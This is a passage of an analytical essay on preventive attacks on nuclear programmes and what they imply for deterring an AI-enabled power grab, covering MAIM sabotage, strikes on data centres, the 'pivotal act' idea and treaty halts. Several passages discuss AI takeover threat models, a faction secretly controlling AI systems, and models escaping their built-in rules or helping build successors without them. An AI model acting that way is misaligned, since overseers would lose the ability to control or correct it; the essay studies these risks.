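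Governments also tended to seek help or permission before attacking. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s, and India hoped to strike Kahuta together with Israel. Neither attack happened, but when Israel asked for help against Iraq and Syria and was turned down, it later bombed their reactors itself.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Iran had bombed it in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded, but did little damage. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. Iraq, which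 was busy fighting Iran, did not go to war over the attack.

In "The Osirak Fallacy" (2006), Richard Betts argued that there was no evidence that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme, and that it may even have accelerated it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, reached a similar conclusion in 2011. On her account, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one. After the raid, Saddam ordered a large secret programme, which had brought Iraq close to a weapon by 1991. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and had to start again with uranium, and that Saddam might have launched a secret programme anyway. No one can know what he would have done otherwise, but the raid clearly did not end the danger, and it made the programme much harder to see. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear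 facilities in the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it did not know that they existed or where they were.

After that war, UN inspectors dismantled what was left, but American leaders were never sure that the work was complete. By 2002 most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. President George W. Bush's government feared that Iraq would build a bomb or give weapons to terrorists. It described the war it was planning as pre-emptive, although no Iraqi attack was imminent. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The American team that searched Iraq afterwards concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Saddam had stayed vague about his weapons, partly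 to deter Iran.

Well over 100,000 people died in the Iraq War and its aftermath. The war was fought over a nuclear threat that did not exist, and it is probably the best evidence that false beliefs can lead to a preventive war even when inspectors are on the ground.

The attack on Syria went much better for Israel. In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and asked Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be easy, but he refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September. It did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's leaders not to retaliate. They bulldozed the site, and few foreign leaders complained. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to rebuild the reactor. But al-Kibar was a very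 favourable target because the reactor was not yet running and Syria's programme depended on that one site.

### Iran, from sabotage to war

Iran spread its nuclear programme over many sites, which made it harder to stop. In the late 2000s the United States and Israel tried to sabotage it with a computer worm, Stuxnet. The worm damaged the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz, probably destroying about 1,000 of some 9,000. Iran replaced them within months, and no war followed.

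The 2015 nuclear agreement did more to slow Iran's nuclear program. According to the Obama administration, it lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched some of its uranium to 60% purity. Weapons need about 90%, and enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

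On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The strikes therefore added roughly half a year to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to build one.

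Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The first campaign had not settled the dispute, so Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection to the theory applies here. President Trump's government said it wanted to stop an Iranian bomb, but it also cited regime change and Iran's massacre of protesters, so this was not purely a preventive war. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had named the closing of the strait as a possible consequence of attacking Iran. An April ceasefire and a June agreement to end the war both broke down. By November the war had cost the United States $48 billion in military spending, and it was still going on in early December.

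But the war seems to have done little further damage to Iran's nuclear programme. In May, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. Reuters' sources explained that the American attacks had concentrated on Iran's leaders and conventional forces. Much of the nuclear material is also probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, is more impressed. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported that the Institute's analysts found a major setback to Iran's ability to make weapons. The Institute's head, David Albright, thinks the killing of Iranian scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The two assessments are partly compatible, because a country can have enough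 uranium for a bomb and still lack the people to design one. Even the Institute's Spencer Faragasso says in Citizen Digital's *Iran nuclear programme suffers 'set back' but not wiped out* that the gains "are not permanent by any means".

All these estimates are now less reliable because inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA no longer knows where this stockpile is, and it doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack again. It also worries that inspectors' findings would reach Washington and guide the next strikes, as The Jerusalem Post's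 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported in November. The four Western powers on the IAEA's board call this "stonewalling", and it may be, but a government under threat of bombing has a reason to hide its most valuable sites. Attacks can therefore destroy the openness that any later agreement would need.

Stephen N R points out in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap to move towards a bomb. However, a former adviser to the supreme leader suggested in November that Iran might enrich uranium to 90%, supposedly for propulsion. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raises the possibility that the war has strengthened Iran's case for a weapon. Force has not made Iran more willing to compromise so far. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were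 unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). At the end of November, Trump was still offering a deal and threatening to bomb a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain if he resumed strikes on nuclear sites.

### Would nuclear powers be treated the same way?

The United States and China, the countries most likely to lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and there are almost no recorded attacks on the nuclear programmes of nuclear-armed countries. In 1991, Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but they landed far from it. Iran struck the town of Dimona during the 2026 war, and Iranian state television called the strike retaliation for an attack on Natanz. Both attacks came during wars already under way, decades after Israel acquired the bomb.

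Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation does not deter attackers is a poor guide to AI, because they studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries could hurt an attacker but not destroy its cities, whereas a country that bombed American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. A country building its first bomb goes through a period when others can attack it without that risk, but an AI project in a nuclear-armed state would have no such period.

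The sample also has gaps. Historians know about Kennedy's deliberations because American archives are fairly open, but most Soviet and Chinese records are not, so there were probably more near-attacks than anyone has counted. Some governments may also have given up a nuclear programme, or never started one, because they expected an attack, and such cases are easy to miss.

But the stakes in these cases, as in Belfield's examples of acquiescence, were lower than they might be with AI. Johnson's advisers could reasonably conclude that the United States would cope with a China that could deter it but not rule it. Still, the restraint of 1949, 1964 and 1969 suggests that leaders need a lot of convincing before they attack a great power.

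The historical cases would be a better guide if the AI project were in a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. A hostile neighbour with a strong air force might well bomb such a project.

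## Could threats of sabotage deter a power grab?

A government that does not want to fight over a rival's AI project has milder ways to slow it down. It can impose sanctions, stop selling advanced chips to the rival, or bar it from renting computing power from cloud companies. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. A government can also spy on the project, or steal its best model and so remove the need for an attack. More severe options are covert disruption, open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres or their power supply. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, ranks nuclear detonations as the most severe option. Delaney thinks states are much less likely to take the severe steps than the mild ones.

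The milder steps are clearly feasible. Even military systems can be hacked. In November 2026, hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (Ma, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, 2026). It is much less clear whether threatening such steps could persuade anyone to give up a bid for lasting power.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a system of deterrence based on sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should think the bid worth making.

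They believe that MAIM already roughly describes the situation. A superintelligence could threaten other states whether or not its owner kept control of it, so rivals have a reason to stop it, and they also have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A country that tried to protect all of this would fall behind in the race. Spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, so they would hardly need a new doctrine.

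But if MAIM is already in force, there is little public sign of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a critique by David Abecassis, *Refining MAIM* (2025). It asks why, apart from export controls, nobody seems to be threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop AI progress. Governments may not yet believe that superintelligence is close, or the sabotage may be secret.

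The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. The two work quite differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Threatened response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Intended effect of the response | Destroys the attacker's country | Makes the project fail |
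| Evidence of the forbidden act | Missile launches, which are hard to miss | Signs of progress, which rivals may misread |

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They found that MAIM lacks four of them (a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see, a known culprit, and a shared understanding of the rules) and thought the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The prospect of sabotage, they argue, can deter a state even if it would never learn who the saboteur was. That seems right, but they also want sabotage to serve as a warning that worse will follow, and the victim of an anonymous attack does not know whom to negotiate with.

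Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep sabotage limited. Governments would plan a series of responses, from mild to severe, so that a rival has a chance to back down at each step. They would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let each other verify where chips are and how they are used. Most unusually, they would avoid protecting their own projects so well that nobody could sabotage them.

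### Would rivals see it coming?

Rivals can only sabotage a project they know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they would know. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. Fourth, a government that catches a foreign spy in a laboratory cannot tell whether the spy came to monitor progress or steal secrets.

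Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and order an attack, or they might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself. They argue that without MAIM, governments would have the same bad information and no agreed way to respond to it. They expect the threat of sabotage to improve visibility, because it gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

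MIRI argues that using threats of sabotage to secure inspections is circular, because a government needs the inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger the threat. The government could instead threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ordinary spying can support the threat at first, and formal verification can come later. Iran is a discouraging precedent, because it has kept inspectors away from its nuclear sites since the bombing.

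### What would count as a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks and his co-authors name one red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which a huge number of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But a laboratory can approach this line gradually. AI systems already do part of the work, and their share could rise a little every month without giving a rival an obvious moment to object.

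MIRI adds that AI capabilities tend to advance together. A company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, even if that wasn't the goal. Foreign governments have to judge a model's capabilities from outside the company, when even its developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be and often find ways to improve it after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce rules that only require people to be "reasonable". As a last resort, Hendrycks and Khoja write, an early act of sabotage can show a rival where the line is.

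The power grid is not a very close comparison, though. Shutting down another country's electricity is sudden and deliberate, while a company could move gradually into fully automated research without any official deciding that it should.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see a violation more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would also rule out much useful AI that nobody fears, and a government might well doubt that its rival would risk a conflict over a stockpile of chips.

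### Sabotage may only cause delay

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic problem in a 2025 commentary on MAIM. The threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as it would if a rival sabotaged it.

How reliable sabotage must be to deter a power grab depends on how much success would be worth relative to its cost. Suppose that a project to achieve dominance costs *C*, that success would be worth *V*, and that sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. If nothing else is at stake, the project is worth attempting whenever (1 − *s*) × *V* is greater than *C*. Sabotage therefore has to work more than 90% of the time to deter the project if dominance is worth ten times the cost, and more than 99% of the time if it is worth a hundred times the cost.

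MIRI doubts that sabotage could be anywhere near that reliable. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and even the Stuxnet worm missed most of the Iranian centrifuges at Natanz. *Against racing to AGI* argues that algorithms and chips will keep improving whatever happens to any one data centre, so a project will eventually need much less hardware. Deterrence could therefore slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently.

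Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only has to hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. A state that pressed on regardless would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They don't believe that a state would press on whatever the consequences if it expected sabotage in response.

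A better defence is that rivals care more about the gap between them than about the leader's absolute level. If the United States is six months ahead of China, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, a six-month delay wipes out its lead. This argument works only if the follower is not sabotaged too. MIRI reports that in war games the two sides usually sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly, which leaves the gap much as it was.

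### Who deters the saboteur?

A state that threatens sabotage also has to fear the response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project, and the United States could raise that risk by promising massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. But if that threat has kept hackers away from the American power grid, it would presumably help protect American data centres from sabotage too.

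The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may do so, but both sides would have to accept it at about the same time. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A victim that sees the sabotage as an unprovoked attack is likely to retaliate, even if the attacker considers it self-defence.

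Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that agreed steps would at least make escalation less chaotic. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison has looked weaker since the much larger war of 2026.

Supporters and critics disagree most sharply about whether to protect AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a project became almost immune to hackers and saboteurs, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might even prefer preventive war once it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. RAND researchers have mostly favored protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want to make the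 AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

The Cold War gives some support to RAND's argument. Each superpower's cities were vulnerable, but enough of its missiles would have survived a surprise attack to make one pointless. Under MAIM, the AI projects themselves are vulnerable, so a government that expects sabotage has a reason to strike first. However, a project's resilience would reassure a rival only if the rival could accept the project's success. A rival that expected to lose everything would still look for a way to stop it.

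### A breakthrough might come too fast

MIRI also worries that an intelligence recursion could finish before anyone had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it takes months or years in most projections, which they consider plenty of time. If it turned out to be faster, they add, inspections would let governments set earlier red lines.

Months may not be enough time to respond. Officials have to notice the recursion, convince their leaders, try a mild response and wait to see whether it works before they try a harsher one. In 2007 Israel bombed Syria's reactor about half a year after getting good evidence of it, and a reactor is much easier to recognise than recursion. A government that felt short of time might skip the mild steps, which are supposed to make MAIM safe.

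A very slow breakthrough would cause a different problem for the theory, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to frighten anyone. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. He estimates a 70% chance, roughly, that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will accurately describe what happens.

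The same figures, which are one person's guesses, imply a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. This suggests that MAIM could fail dangerously almost as often as it succeeds.

### Attacks on data centres in war

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney could still write that launching missiles at data centres was widely seen as unacceptable, but such attacks became common in 2026.

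On 1 March 2026, early in the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Services including banking and payments failed (Kahn, 2026). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta as targets, and another strike on Amazon in Bahrain was reported the next day, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

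In October Ukraine attacked three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Russia's biggest bank was building. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre belonging to the Ukrainian company Datagroup. The company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October.

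Owners and governments have responded mainly by limiting the damage. Amazon helped customers move to other regions and promised to replace its equipment. In September it admitted that it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had recovered using backups or copies. Insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive, and some in Russia have proposed better protection for data centres. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing their plans for Stargate UAE, an enormous AI campus that Iran has threatened by name.

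None of these attacks was a known attempt to stop someone from building superintelligence, and all of them came in wars that had already begun. But they matter to the argument about delay, because they suggest that the same kind of attack may set one country back much further than another. Most of Amazon's customers recovered, while Yandex's supercomputers use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. The review of Stargate UAE is a rare sign that threats can change plans for AI. But the Emirates are only hosting a data centre, which they can give up much more easily than the United States or China could give up the race for dominance.

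Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit important computing sites inside nuclear-armed Russia, and Russia kept fighting with conventional weapons. This is mildly reassuring about escalation, but the two countries had already been at war for more than four years, and an attack in peacetime would be a much bigger step. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war as well. On 18 October, someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Lithuania, allegedly on Russian orders, though CEOBS thinks the real target was probably satellite equipment kept there.

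### Threatening a state to stop a company or a faction

MAIM is a theory about states, but a technological power grab might begin in a company or in one part of a government. If China threatens to sabotage American AI projects, it is counting on the American government to restrain the companies that run them. The government could do that, but MIRI suggests it might not, for fear of hurting its own chance of winning.

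A foreign state could also threaten the company directly. In some ways a company should be easier to deter than a state, because it has no missiles and its investors, insurers and customers can desert it. The Gulf attacks show how exposed companies are. But if its government protects it, a company's leaders may feel safe enough to continue, and an attack on the company could bring that government into the conflict.

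A hidden faction would be the hardest to deter. Foreign spies might find a fleet of AI systems without learning who secretly controlled them, and the faction might need no data centres beyond those the state already used. Its members would also weigh the risks differently from a government, because they would gain the power while the rest of the country suffered most of the damage from sabotage or war. If they had already broken the law, they might think it safer to go on than to stop.

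Sabotage from abroad could even help a small group seize power at home, by giving it an excuse for secrecy and emergency powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want researchers to study whether MAIM would concentrate power in ways that make such a takeover easier. But inspections meant to reassure foreign rivals could also expose a domestic conspiracy. And if the threat of sabotage kept a country from building a superintelligence, there would be none for a faction to capture.

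Foreign governments that stayed out of what looked like a domestic coup might act too late. By the time the group behind the coup turned its AI against them, it might already be strong enough to protect its data centres and punish anyone who attacked.

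## Could the leading group reassure the rest of the world?

A group with a technological lead has good reason to calm other people's fears, since a frightened rival might sabotage its project or start a preventive war. The group may also believe it is acting for everybody's benefit. Some people who work on AI safety have argued that a well-meaning group should take control, at least of everyone else's AI.

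### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single large action, by a single group, that moves humanity off a dangerous path. The best-known advocate of such an act is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If a careful project builds a safe AGI and does nothing with it, he expects a careless project to build a deadly one perhaps six months or a year later. He therefore thinks the careful project has to use its AI to stop the others, and that nothing mild would be enough. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which most AI runs.

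In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could kill everyone and that some project will eventually build an unsafe one if the world lets it. But he denies that the first company to build AGI must therefore attack the rest. He thinks such a company will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can help bring in regulation.

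Critch also thinks the plan does harm years before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people willing to hack into competitors, destroy their hardware or threaten them. Some of those people will change jobs, and word of the plan will get out. Other companies will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will rush and take more risks to get AGI first. If the company succeeds, it will feel pressure to use its AI quickly, before anyone can shut it down. Critch was writing about companies, but a foreign government that heard of such a plan would have the same fears and could respond with military force.

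He does not object to force as such. He wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning to build them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines several states and companies each installing part of a system for disabling hardware.

Yudkowsky answered in a comment on Critch's follow-up that this only makes the coercion harder to see. Somebody would have to run the pulse emitters, monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He had talked of burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Other defenders said that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. They worried that careful projects are slower than careless ones, so any extra hurdle could give the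 careless ones the lead. They also thought a taboo on discussing pivotal acts would leave people unprepared if one proved necessary. Some preferred gentler versions, such as running thousands of fast digital copies of the best human thinkers to monitor the world's AI projects.

Much of this disagreement is about how hopeless ordinary politics is. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain will accept a lot of hostility for a chance to prevent it. But the defenders don't really answer Critch's point about fear. Outsiders can't tell a benevolent group from one that only claims to be, and if an American company burned China's chips to save humanity, the attack would look to Beijing like the start of a war. The defenders also want people to discuss pivotal acts openly, for decades if possible, which would give every rival plenty of warning.

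### Promises that cost something

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage against them. They propose restraint, meaning that a leading country credibly commits not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would badly hurt the country even if it won.

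Anyone can promise restraint, so the promise has to cost something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Dominance may be worth more than a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey published rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
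| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for good behaviour | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize them | A dominant leader may not miss the chips, or may take them back |

An example with invented numbers shows why sunk costs fail to reassure a rival in the model. Suppose that dominating the rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave either of them 20 worse off. The restrained leader would spend up to 20 on gestures that prevented the war. The aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war would also allow domination later. Since the aggressive leader would match anything the restrained one was willing to spend, the spending doesn't help the rival tell them apart.

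A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is larger than the gain from attacking. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 30, the aggressive leader promises restraint, waits, attacks and still comes out 70 ahead. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive leader keeps its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which is Powell's commitment problem in an extreme form. Sums that seem enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Other countries normally punish a promise-breaker in later dealings, but a dominant country might not need them. American voters might not mind much either if their president broke a promise to an enemy.

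The type shift problem is that the leader's aims can change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. Even if Chinese spies could read the current president's mind, they would learn little about how a successor would behave with more power than anyone has ever had.

The leader might try to rule out an attack altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. Such a missile only has to detect its own location, whereas a weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to determine whether one is happening, and both sides would try to fool it. With either kind of weapon, the leader would have to restrict most of its arsenal and prove that it had no unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything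 like this today.

### A rule written into the AI

One of their more practical suggestions is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty. An AI that reliably followed the rule would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, even if the American president asked it to.

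Suppose Chinese officials read such a rule in the specification of the best American model. Before relying on it, they would have to believe that:

- the training worked, although users still get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent;
- nobody had removed the rule, which is cheap to do for anyone who has a copy of the model;
- the United States had no secret model without the rule, which might require tracking most of the computing power in the country;
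- the model would not help to build a successor that lacked the rule;
- the model had not produced some innocent-looking invention that engineers could turn into a weapon without its help.

If the officials were 80% sure of each of the five, and the five were independent, they would think the rule had only a 33% chance of protecting them.

Other countries might also wonder what a rule that AI must respect sovereignty means. The United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another country. Patell and Guest point out that the United States could justify crushing a rival in the same way, and an AI trained to follow the rule might accept the argument.

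A fearful rival should therefore not treat the rule as a guarantee. It should still somewhat prefer an America with the rule to one without it, especially if the government has to follow a public procedure to change the rule and keeps a record of every exemption. Officials who wanted to attack would then need the cooperation of more people, any of whom might object or tell a journalist. A rule that nobody could remove would be more convincing but also dangerous, because nobody could correct the AI's aims if they turned out to be wrong, and a dictator could use the same technique to make his own aims permanent.

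Laws also have loopholes. Patell and Guest want Congress to have more say over any first strike. But a 2014 war powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Some reassurances could even backfire, since new safeguards for secret AI weapons would lead rivals to suspect that such weapons were coming.

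### Why a rival's doubts help

A rival can more easily hold back from attacking if it is unsure about the leader's power and aims. Suppose the rival is 95% sure that a decisive advantage is possible, 95% sure that the United States would then get one, and 95% sure that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Together, these imply about an 86% chance of disaster in the rival's eyes. In the worked example of a state choosing between war and waiting, the state attacked only if it put the chance of being overtaken above about 78%. If American restraint lowers the third figure from 95% to 85%, the overall chance falls to 77%, and the rival waits.

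So the leader doesn't have to convince its rival completely. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise only has to last until it does. This is the best argument for trying restraint, and it is a good one where open war is concerned. It is weaker for sabotage, because a state might resort to that when it is far less afraid, and a small gain in trust might not prevent it.

### Resilience or a halt

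Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies on a resilient AI industry and much less on promises. They also want the United States to develop counters to its rivals' new AI weapons, but they do not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr adds formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, though he thinks the two trust each other too little for pledges to achieve much on their own. He puts more weight on the ability to retaliate, as in the Cold War.

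Under a strategy like this, a frightened state mainly has to trust its own defences. But it also has to trust Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so that nobody suddenly gains an overwhelming lead. Resilience may well be enough if he is right, but well-protected data centres will not save a country that a superintelligence can disarm. Many countries also couldn't afford such defences.

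MIRI's researchers want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's top chips at the time, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

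The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine these limits. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs just enough computing power to be banned today could be trained below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in countries that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over, and it could not annex territory or change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles MAIM, the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, except that members would agree on the forbidden acts beforehand and have inspectors check for them.

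A frightened state would have to trust the inspectors and the judgement of any member that decided to attack, since the treaty's governing council would review an attack only afterwards. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection. It seems either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, although each would also keep spying on the other. Smaller countries would have to trust both powers. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for limited force, but the much larger war that followed in 2026 suggests that such limits are hard to keep.

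Some advocates of a halt admit that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. That answer is reasonable if the halt holds, but if it fails, the officials who run the monitoring would be in the best position to hide a project of their own.

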